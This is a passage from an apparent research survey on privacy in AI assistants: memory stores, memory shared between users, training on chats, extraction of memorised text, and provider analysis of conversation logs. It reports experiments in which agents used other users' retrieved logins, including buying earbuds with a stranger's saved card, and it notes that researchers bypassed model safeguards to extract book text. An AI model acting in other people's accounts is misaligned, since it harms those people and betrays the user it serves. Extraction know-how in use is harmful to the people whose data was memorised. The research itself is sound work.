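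Yang and colleagues tried several remedies on A-Mem and MemGPT. A stronger privacy instruction cut disclosure with MemGPT from 11.1% to 5.9% but made no clear difference with A-Mem. Masking personal details in the records eliminated disclosure with both systems, but task completion with A-Mem fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. Supplying one record instead of five also eliminated disclosure, and completion fell only to 13.2%.

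The most successful remedy was a second model that checked each finished reply and removed whatever the task did not permit. Disclosure fell to zero with A-Mem and to 0.3% with MemGPT, while task completion rose to about 28% with both. But the checking model received a description of what each task permitted, which a real assistant would usually have to guess. Completion also improved mainly because some tasks rewarded leaving out private details.

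Another approach is to change what users send. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite users' questions so that they no longer revealed sensitive information about them. More than 94% of the rewrites did this while keeping the question's original purpose. This could prevent many sensitive notes, but a tool that considers one question at a time has the same weakness as a filter on individual records. For example, nothing in a request to note an appointment date would call for a rewrite.

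### What users gain

Memory can save a user a good deal of work. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it recommends a particular trigger for the photographer's camera and flash. OpenAI chose this example itself, and its tests measure whether ChatGPT uses remembered facts correctly, not how much users benefit.

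MemJoin provides some independent evidence that memory helps. Average helpfulness was between 1.68 and 1.82 out of 3 with the memory systems and 0.94 with no history. Much of the difference probably arose because the model without history declined all or part of the request in 53.1% of replies, compared with 10.0% or fewer when it had memory. The result therefore supports memory for requests that refer to earlier conversations, but provides little evidence about questions that stand alone.

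The facts most useful for an assistant to remember are often the most sensitive. Zaman and Hoque describe people who use ChatGPT as an informal doctor because doctors are scarce or expensive where they live. Someone managing a chronic illness this way would benefit from an assistant that tracked their symptoms and medicines, but could be badly harmed if an employer or relative saw the notes. By default, Claude doesn't remember sensitive topics, which avoids some of that danger. However, a user with a gluten allergy must allow sensitive topics before Claude will remember the allergy when it suggests recipes.

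Separating memories by purpose may work better than storing everything or nothing. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT offers a setting that prevents chats inside a project and chats outside it from drawing on each other. A user could keep medical questions in one project and work emails in another, so that the assistant would not use notes about a clinic when writing to a manager. This limits which facts the assistant can combine in a reply, but the user has to anticipate which facts should stay apart, and the provider still holds all of them under one account.

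## Memory shared between users

An assistant can use what it learned from one person to help another, without retraining, if their sessions share a memory store. Suppose an employee discovers, after several failed attempts with the office assistant, that the expenses website rejects receipts larger than two megabytes. The assistant's software saves a note. When a colleague files a claim the next week, the software adds the note to the new session, and the claim goes through on the first try.

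Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe such a system with two operations. After user u makes a request x, the agent gives a reply y and takes actions a, and a write operation W updates the store from S to S′:

S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a).

When another user v later makes a request x′, a read operation R selects z, the part of the store that the model will see:

z = R(S′, v, x′).

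Personal memory contains only entries from a user's own sessions, while shared memory can also contain entries from other users' sessions. These entries may be procedures, facts or reusable code. Some agents instead keep one long conversation, as in a group chat, and the model reads all of it no matter which user is asking.

The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally draw on a single account. Researchers mostly discuss shared memory for groups. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists hospitals, workplaces, campuses and households as settings that need more study. It is hard to tell how many organisations already use shared memory. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that deployed assistants pool their users' memories, but it cites research papers for this, not product documents.

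### Sharing procedures but not preferences

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShareMem, a system that shares methods between users and keeps their preferences private. Each user has a separate assistant with two collections of notes. One holds preferences, such as how the user likes to name files. The other holds experiences, which describe how to do a task and which preferences to check while doing it.

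ShareMem updates its notes in two stages. After a session, a language model compares what happened with up to five similar experiences in the user's own collection, then adds, replaces or removes entries. The model is instructed to replace personal details with general descriptions, so a particular airline might become "the user's preferred airline". Only the changes from this stage go on to the second, where the model uses them to revise a pool shared by all users.

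For a new task, the assistant receives up to five experiences in total from the user's collection and the shared pool. Preferences come through a separate channel. The software fixes whose preferences this channel can search, so the model cannot retrieve another user's.

Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem with four language models on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on recorded copies of real websites. Compared with memory kept to one user, sharing raised the proportion of steps the models got right by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points. The test favoured sharing, because the receiving user never had experience of the website. With one of the models, Qwen 3.6, the gain fell from 4.10 points to 1.30 when about half the tasks involved a site already covered by the user's own memory, and disappeared (−0.13) when nearly all of them did.

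Sharing everyone's preferences as well lowered average scores below ShareMem's for all four models on both benchmarks that involved preferences. The difference was 0.2 to 3.2 points on VitaBench 2.0, which simulates services such as deliveries and travel, and 1.3 to 7.6 points on MemoryCode, a set of programming tasks. The models sometimes applied another person's preference even though it was labeled with its owner and the instructions forbade copying it. An audit by a language model attributed to this error between 3% and 4% of the failures in which the model had seen other people's preferences.

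On VitaBench, a user's own preferences raised Qwen's average success from 7.0% to 26.9%, while sharing experiences between users added only about two percentage points to what personal memory achieved. Personal facts therefore seem to help mainly the person they describe, and much of the benefit of sharing may be possible without using anyone else's personal facts.

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for this from MIXUA, a system developed at Amazon that chooses an audience for each note. The audience can include only users and agents for whom the note's lesson is valid and whom it can reach without exposing the person it came from. In practice there are four possible audiences, because a note can be open to other users, to other agents, to both or to neither.

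Wang and colleagues compared these arrangements using five simulated users and seven agents. The users stated their document formatting preferences only in the first of three rounds, so the later rounds tested whether the memory had kept them.

| Who can read the notes | Gain in tasks passed, in points | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|
| One user with one agent | 4.3 | 80% |
| One user with any agent | 8.8 | 37% |
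| Any user with one agent | 5.1 | 12% |
| Everyone | 11.5 | 11% |
| MIXUA, with all four audiences and a regular review | 16.3 | 89% |

The store open to everyone gained 11.5 points without the material the system had marked as protected, and adding that material brought only another 1.7 points. Some of the gains in the table came from repetition, since the same tasks returned in later rounds and a note could contain the solution. On tasks that nobody had attempted before, MIXUA gained 10.1 points and the store open to everyone gained 5.5.

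The benefit of sharing also depends on the quality of the shared procedures. ShareMem's success rate fell from 46.6% to 40.7% when Hu and colleagues built its notes from a model's own attempts at the tasks, including its mistakes, instead of from human demonstrations. With memory kept to one user, the success rate was 40.4% under the same conditions, so sharing had almost no advantage left.

### Errors that spread without an attacker

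A procedure that works for one user can be wrong for another. Suppose a hospital analyst asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the definition. A colleague who means the previous calendar year then asks the same question and gets the wrong number, with no sign that an earlier user's definition produced it.

Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and paired them with later tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o could complete correctly without the conventions. In two databases of intensive-care records, the earlier convention changed the outcome of 60% and 71% of later runs. In a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent could read everyone's earlier messages, it changed the outcome of 57%. In one Slack case,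 a user had agreed that the main channel was for official announcements, so the agent later posted another user's survey to a smaller channel, which halved the survey's audience.

In the database with the 71% rate, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and only 2% were missing ones, so a user would seldom have noticed a problem. The rates do not show how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions and tasks that were likely to conflict. They show that an agent readily applies one person's rule to another person's work. (A store can pass on an agent's goals in the same way, which is more a problem of control than of privacy.)

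### Other people's notes and passwords

Retrieval can reveal information about the first user, which contamination does not necessarily do. Memory software commonly selects notes by similarity of meaning, regardless of whose they are. If many patients' notes are in one store, the closest match to one patient's question about a biopsy may be a note about another patient's biopsy.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study of this problem by Mudgal and colleagues. Using synthetic users, they traced leaks between users to searches of a shared memory store that returned another person's entries. A curious or hostile user could also try to cause such a leak deliberately. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presents prompts that extract stored records from agents that keep all users' histories together.

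So and colleagues examined memory entries that contain passwords. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put 763 past logins into one store. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved for the agent included another user's login.

The agents rarely used these logins when the notes kept their ordinary wording, acting in another person's account in at most 3 of 60 runs. But when So and colleagues presented only the closest note and described it as the current user's own record, a DeepSeek model used another person's account in 34 to 36 of 60 runs.

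A harder test replaced one of the user's logins with somebody else's and presented it as the user's. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs and made changes to it in up to 43%. Some of these runs passed AppWorld's official check of whether the agent had done the task. In one, the agent used the other person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user wanted.

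The misuse nearly vanished when the user's own login was also in memory. Shared memory would often lack that protection, since for 79.5% of required apps, every login retrieved belonged to someone else. A test would therefore exaggerate the immediate harm if it counted only exposure, and would miss purchases on a stranger's card if it counted only completed tasks.

### Private facts in a workspace

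Agents that work with files can pick up private information that nobody meant to give them. Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding invented personal details in the folders where MIXUA's agents worked, including a half-completed loan application in a file called "form.txt". They used individual answers to a privacy survey to decide which facts each simulated user considered private, so the same kind of fact could be private for one user and not for another.

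MIXUA splits the record of each session into a reusable part and a protected part, and sends each to a separate writer. Anything written from the protected part can go only into its owner's memory, regardless of the writer's judgment. Planted facts appeared in memory where they were forbidden in at most 0.02% of checks. However, the agents opened a planted file in only 11% to 26% of attempts, so some of the facts may never have had a chance to leak.

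Preferences leaked more often, with one user's preference appearing in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. These preferences were trivial, such as date formats, but a distinctive habit could help a reader link notes to a person. The higher rate suggests that the system is better at recognising an obvious secret, such as a loan application, than a personal detail mixed in with instructions for a task.

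*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in agents shared within organisations. Its benchmark specifies whether a piece of information suits the task and which users may have it. Better system design reduced leaks, but even leading models could not reliably filter out information unsuited to the task or restrict information to authorised users.

### What each safeguard misses

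Safeguards for shared memory have received comparatively little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found that they focused more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it.

The most reliable safeguard is to give each user a separate store. When So and colleagues tried 54 combinations of note style, search method and number of notes, another user's login appeared for between 28.9% and 99.6% of required apps. Only separate stores eliminated the exposure. But complete separation also gives up the benefits of sharing, and it doesn't protect people who appear in someone else's notes. For example, a clinic receptionist's private store would still contain patients' names.

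One memory store can serve every user if a filter limits each search to the entries the current user may read. The filter has to work in every part of the software that searches the store. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that one memory system, AgentMemory, failed a test of isolation between users. According to a later bug report, a shared search function had left out a filter meant to keep different agents' memories apart.

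Filters also depend on correct records of ownership, which are hard to reconstruct later. When So and colleagues asked a language model to identify the owners of unlabelled logins, it succeeded for 69% overall, but for none in which the username was a phone number.

Another approach is to write the owner's name into the note itself, where the model can see it. In otherwise identical notes, this cut use of the wrong account from 92 of 305 runs to 1. The name's position seems to matter. A tag at the end of the line reduced these errors from 28 of 35 runs to none for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Claude Sonnet 5.

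Naming an owner in a note influences the model but does not restrict it. When So and colleagues wrongly named the current user as the owner, one model used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and a second model did so in 19. With a different layout, the counts were 32 and 30. They therefore recommend taking the owner's name from an authenticated login and treating it as a second layer of protection behind separate stores.

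The software can also check entries after retrieving them but before the model reads them. The survey reports that such a check stopped the leaks in MemLeak, as did separate stores and ownership filters. But permission to read an entry does not determine what the agent may tell somebody else, which the survey treats as a separate check.

Permissions can also go out of date. A colleague who leaves a project should lose access to its notes and to any summary the software made from them. A summary of several people's entries has no single owner, and the survey argues that it needs a separate check covering everything that went into it. Checking entries one at a time would also miss the problem MemJoin tested, in which several permitted entries together reveal a secret.

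Summaries make deletion harder too. The survey describes LinEra, a system that records which sources the model could see when it wrote each memory and erases every memory that depended on a deleted source. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the memories. When it worked from four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%. The test used individual conversations, but operators of a shared pool that merges many users' experiences would face the same choice between losing a lot of useful material and keeping traces of what a user asked to delete.

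The remaining safeguard is abstraction, which means removing whatever is specific to one user before sharing a note. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each entry before saving it. In the Slack workspace, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. In the two hospital databases, it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the entries there included code. For example, the rewriting removed the sentence about rounding costs to whole numbers but left the code that did the rounding, and the agent copied that code.

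Abstraction that works as intended can still reveal a secret, because the procedure itself may be secret. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group whose agent records useful laboratory methods in a shared "playbook". The methods name nobody, but a colleague who asks what the group has been doing could learn the direction of someone's unpublished work. In a company, employees who came across a new shared procedure for preparing redundancy letters would learn that job cuts were coming.

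## Training a model on its users' conversations

An operator can delete a note from a shared memory store or restrict who may read it. Training is harder to undo, because nobody can find one user's contribution in the weights and remove it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users who turn training off keep their chats out of future training, but the data stays in runs already in progress and in models already trained.

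### From a conversation to the weights

A provider first selects conversations that could improve the model, leaving out those that its terms exclude, such as chats from most business accounts. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats, assess the replies and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models.

The provider also filters the text. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers, according to its Copilot privacy page, and Anthropic uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". Outsiders can't tell how well such filters work. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Stanford researcher Jennifer King complains of "very little transparency" about what companies remove.

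In supervised training, the provider gives the model a conversation x and a good reply y, and adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely. If the reply consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. The user's message affects the prediction, but the model does not practise writing the message itself.

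In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can come from ratings or from users' behaviour, such as buying a recommended product or asking the same question again.

### What the providers' terms allow

The table compares four assistants, using the companies' own terms. Its main sources are OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and the Google and Microsoft pages already mentioned.

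| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Yes, unless the user opts out; not for under-18s or in some countries |
| Chats covered by opting out | New ones | Old and new ones | Future ones | Past, present and future ones, within 30 days |
| Exceptions to the opt-out | The whole conversation, if the user rates a reply | Rated conversations, and chats flagged for safety review | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of chats | Human review of suspected violations continues |
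| Consumer retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training | 18 months by default; up to three years for reviewed chats | 18 months by default |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default; feedback is an exception | Separate Workspace terms | No training on organisational accounts |

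Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek as services that train on consumer chats by default, although Anthropic presents training as something users choose to allow. Christakis recommends that clicking a feedback button should never override an opt-out. He also proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training or advertising and very little human review.

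Opting out has limits even when it works as promised. Google states that its activity settings do not control whether it processes chats into anonymised data to improve its services. An opt-out also covers only what that user typed. If an employee who has discussed a manager with the AI opts out, the model can still be trained on colleagues' chats about the same manager.

### Strings, membership and patterns

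A trained model can expose its users by repeating a string one of them typed, such as a phone number. It can also reveal that a particular person's data was in the training set, which would be sensitive if the data came from an addiction clinic. Or it can learn a pattern that appears only across many users' conversations.

Researchers test for membership in the training data by checking, for example, whether a model assigns a higher probability to a person's record than to similar records it was not trained on. Average results can be misleading. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which the test barely beat chance overall but was almost perfectly accurate for some patients, disproportionately those from under-represented groups.

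Microsoft states that its models learn "general relationships in language" and do not memorise specific conversations. That is reassuring about personal details such as phone numbers, but a fact shared by many users is a general relationship in the data. If hundreds of employees discuss a merger, a model could learn to associate the two companies without memorising anybody's message.

A model can memorise text without learning what it implies. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chats into training data and found that models memorised them but could not assign a meaningful likelihood to descriptions of the people taking part. This is evidence against models inferring a person's traits from that person's chats. It does not settle whether a model could learn a company's plans from the chats of 500 employees, whose messages would all push the weights in a similar direction.

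### Recovering training text from models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested how much of a book could be extracted from each of four commercial models in August and September 2025. The best runs recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. Most experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

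A famous book is a poor guide to whether a model would reproduce a private chat, because copies and quotations of the book appear all over the internet. But the results do show that safeguards on a commercial product don't reliably stop the model from outputting memorised text.

Some larger claims have not held up. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book from fine-tuned models. That paper counted matches of only five words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and its prompts included detailed summaries that could reveal the wording.

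Short matches are unreliable evidence of memorization because a good model can guess them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked the open model OLMo 2 32B to complete passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages in its training data, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages outside that data, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives.

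This problem is serious for personal data, which often consists of short strings. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that 5,000 simple prompts to an older model, GPT-J-6B, produced 374 email addresses that were in its training data. But the model almost always wrote something that looked like an address when asked for one, whether or not the address existed, so only a comparison with the training data could show which addresses had leaked.

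A model can also memorise text that nobody could practically extract. Cooper and colleagues found that for some books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating a 50-token passage was enough to show memorisation, though nobody could sample enough replies to see such a passage appear.

Models reproduce far less of their training text in ordinary use than under deliberate attempts to extract it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, 2026) gave three open models everyday sentences and checked the output against the models' complete training data. At most 3 in 10,000 replies were entirely copied passages of 50 tokens or more, compared with 14 to 52 when the prompt was the opening of a training document. When given no prompt or a single common word, the models often copied as much as they did in the extraction attempts, but most of that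 text was licences, code and templates.

### What fine-tuning on chats retains

Experiments on chat-style data give more direct evidence about users. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI added invented customers with four-digit codes to a set of banking queries and fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B on the resulting data. The code always appeared in the reply the model was learning to write. In some runs it also appeared in the customer's message, and in others "[redacted]" replaced it there.

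They then hid the code and measured how highly the model ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities. A code with rank r has an exposure of

log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r,

which is 1 for a rank of 5,000 and reaches its maximum of 13.29 for a rank of 1. When the message had contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions. That corresponds to a rank of about 4,350, barely better than chance. When the message had not contained it, the median code ranked first after only 16 repetitions.

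The difference arises because a model only has to learn to copy the code when the code is in its input. If the code is missing, the model can produce the right reply only by associating the code with the customer. If a privacy filter removed an account number from a user's message but missed it in the assistant's reply, training would therefore teach the model to supply the missing number, which could be worse than not redacting it at all.

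*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models can memorise personal data that appears only in the training inputs. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily reproduce data from both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and that approximate string matching would have undercounted this reproduced data at least tenfold.

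Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They then tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth. Knowing even a little about that person's situation could substantially increase their success. Leakage is therefore partly an aggregation problem, because someone who already has a few facts about a person can use the model to get another. But the method needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which ordinary chat windows don't display.

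### Learning from live use

In periodic retraining, a provider collects conversations, trains a new version of the model, tests it and releases it. If the model learned from live use, the provider would turn users' reactions into rewards and deploy the updated weights soon afterwards, perhaps within hours, which would leave less time for filtering and testing.

The four companies' terms give no training schedule. Anthropic's reference to "training runs" is consistent with periodic retraining, while OpenAI states only that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations. Chatbots designed to learn after release date back to at least 2022. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which examines when a small model learns from feedback on the job and when it decays, cites BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from that year designed to keep learning from its users.

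Recent research has made such learning more practical. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations, using people's chat histories and their comments on replies. The data was fixed, but the paper predicts "major gains" from a deployed model that updates continually. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that rewards based on shoppers' behaviour mainly improved recommendations, while learning from corrections typed into the chat mainly improved the replies. Neither paper shows that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot already uses these methods in a continuous loop.

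Frequent updates could also make recent conversations easier to recover. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on codes that each appeared eight times, some early in training and others late. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the median code ranked about 780th if it appeared early and first if it appeared late. When the learning rate fell towards zero by the end of training, late codes were the hardest to recover. A model that never stops training has no final stage with a learning rate near zero, so its newest conversations might remain exposed.

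Someone could also compare the model's answers before and after an update to guess what the new training conversations contained. This would be easier if the update used only a few thousand conversations than if it used millions.

### Private training methods

Removing duplicates is the simplest protection. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so deleting extra copies reduces the chance that they will reproduce it. This usually lowers the model's quality only slightly, although aggressive removal can discard useful examples that merely look alike. Exact matching would miss messages from 500 employees who describe the same merger in their own words. Deleting those messages would require a filter that could identify the merger as a secret.

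In federated learning, each user's device uses the text stored on it to calculate an adjustment to the model's weights, and sends the provider only that adjustment. The provider averages many adjustments into one update. It never collects the text for training, but the finished model can still memorise it, and an individual adjustment can reveal something about the text used to calculate it. The method suits small models on phones better than a large assistant, which most devices could not train. The provider of a large assistant must usually receive users' messages anyway to answer them.

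Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal about any one user. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method, which clips the adjustments and adds noise to them. To protect whole users, the provider combines all of user u's conversations into one adjustment gᵤ, shrinks it to a maximum length C if necessary, and averages over the n users in the batch:

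g = (1/n) × [Σ gᵤ × min(1, C/‖gᵤ‖) + noise of typical size σC].

Suppose C and σ are both 1 and the batch has 10,000 users. One user can move the average by at most 0.0001, which is also the typical size of the noise in any one direction, so the noise hides that user fairly well. If 500 users all move the average in the same direction, they can shift it by 0.05, or 500 times the noise. Information about the merger can therefore remain detectable despite the noise, for the same reason that it would show up in a differentially private count.

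*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects individual prompts, so heavy users get less protection, as they do in URANIA. Protecting whole users avoids this, but it requires more noise or more users and limits what the model can learn from someone with unusual expertise.

*DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with this kind of privacy often performs substantially worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* finds it unstable and sensitive to its settings. Khadangi and colleagues recovered some of the lost performance by adjusting the clipping and noise during training, which improved results on later tasks by an average of 5.6%.

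### Whether secrets surface in other people's chats

The best-known exposures of chats came from public links and security failures, not from a model recalling a conversation from its weights. Mireshghallah and Li cite reports from 2025 that Google's search engine had indexed ChatGPT conversations and about 370,000 Grok conversations, which users had shared through public links. The leak at Meta came from a software flaw, and DeepSeek left a database open. These causes differ from the one behind a common warning, that whatever someone types into an assistant may turn up in a stranger's conversation.

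The experiments also give little evidence that this happens routinely. The strongest results come from famous books, planted secrets or people trying hard to extract text. A typical private detail appears in few conversations, and some of those are never used for training.

Leaks through training would be hard to notice. A user who received a stranger's account number would probably assume that the model had invented it, and only the provider could check it against the training data. Even if only 1 reply in 100 million disclosed a real secret, a service that wrote a billion replies a day would disclose ten secrets daily, although hardly any user would ever see one.

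A leaked pattern would be even harder to recognise. If a model had learned of a merger from 500 employees' conversations and somebody asked it about the two companies, its answer would look like a shrewd guess.

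## What providers learn by analysing conversation logs

A provider can discover that 500 employees are discussing a merger by running a language model over its stored conversations and reading a summary, without having to train a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all published research based on some version of this method. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's version in unusual detail, including the instructions its models receive. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

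The tool shows analysts what large numbers of people do with Claude without showing them anyone's conversation. It pools conversations on purpose, so users' privacy depends on what it removes in the process.

### From conversations to clusters

Suppose Dana, who works at Harrow Freight in Leeds, asks Claude how to tell a manager about a diagnosis of depression. A small, cheap model then answers a fixed question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted. The answer must be at most two sentences long and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. It might be that the user asked for help telling an employer about a mental health condition.

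The software then groups similar answers. It converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning, then runs an algorithm called k-means. This starts with k provisional centres, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the value secret because people coordinating misuse could use it to estimate how many conversations they could have before the tool detected a pattern.

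The software then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one person might have 200 conversations about a rare illness.

A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each remaining cluster. It reads 50 answers from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside to identify what makes the cluster distinctive. Its instructions forbid private information. Finally, a model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the description could identify an individual, 2 that it could identify an organisation or small community, and 5 that it identifies nobody. The software deletes clusters that score 1 or 2.

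An analyst might therefore see a cluster of 3,000 conversations called "Discuss health conditions with employers" and have no way of knowing that one of them was Dana's.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that this kind of analysis costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, a provider could analyse the 20 million chats in the *New York Times* case for about $9,800.

### Early tests and findings

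To test the tool's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics. The tool matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs.

The researchers tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations, using a model to give scores, with higher scores meaning better privacy. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first model had summarised the conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2, and none of the final clusters scored below 4.

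These results date from 2024, and the privacy result relies on a language model's judgement. The scoring model correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the private examples were harmless descriptions with invented personal details added. An added name or address is probably easier to spot than several ordinary details that together identify someone.

The tool analysed a million conversations from October 2024 and found that more than 10% were about developing websites and mobile apps. It also found thousands of narrower uses, such as interpreting dreams and running fantasy role-playing games. Elder care came up more often in Japanese and Chinese conversations than in others. The tool did not support analysis by location at the time, so it would probably have put the conversations of the forty residents with stomach cramps and fever into a general cluster about illness, without revealing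 that they all lived in one town.

Anthropic can change the privacy protections. For safety investigations, such as finding coordinated misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The minimum group size therefore limits what ordinary analysts and the public can learn, but not what the company can learn.

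### Outside researchers

In spring 2026, three outside teams used the tool for their own studies. Anthropic (2026) believes that no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies of its usage data.

| Team | Conversations | Subject | Clusters Anthropic altered or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% |
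| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | How people feel while using Claude | 3.3% |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | About 250,000 from Claude Code, a programming tool | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% |

The teams wrote the questions but never saw a raw chat. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers and reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. Under the contracts, Anthropic could object only over user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, or material that would help people break its rules.

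The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. These tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises caution about such findings. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault even where there is none worth mentioning. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour titles that describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal help can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each goes into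 only one cluster. The 94% accuracy figure applies only to topics, not to judgements about users' feelings or Claude's behaviour.

Protecting users' privacy makes these errors harder to catch, because researchers cannot compare a cluster with the conversations in it. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

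METR's sample came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The appendix mentions this condition only for Claude Code, so opting out of training apparently does not keep a person's Claude.ai chats out of such studies.

### What counts as a privacy breach

Before publishing the results, Anthropic wrote a threat model describing who might attack the data, what resources they would have, and what would count as success. The assumed attacker is an outsider with all the published results, any publicly available information, and the most capable AI models.

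The threat model covers four kinds of harm. An attacker might show that a named person had discussed bankruptcy with Claude, infer that a particular person had a serious illness, learn something sensitive about a small group such as one local congregation, or uncover a recognisable company's unannounced product plans. Anthropic regards the last as a matter of commercial confidentiality, not personal privacy, but still undertakes to guard against it. This is important because privacy rules designed around individuals can easily miss an organisation's secrets.

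An attack can succeed without identifying any one person. Narrowing a cluster of conversations to twenty people could do a lot of harm if the topic is ending a relationship, but would do little if it is swimming.

Anthropic does not count facts about large anonymous groups as harms. It also accepts that readers can sometimes work out a figure it has withheld. If 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic would treat this as a breach only if it led to one of the four harms.

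Anthropic gave the threat model and results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to find a violation. They identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. But they confidently linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that project.

Anthropic does not consider this a breach, because using popular software does not identify anyone. It still plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording, and run the testers' method on future releases.

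The test covered only what outsiders could learn from published results. The threat model excludes Anthropic's own use of the tool and the security of the stored conversations.

### When many people share a secret

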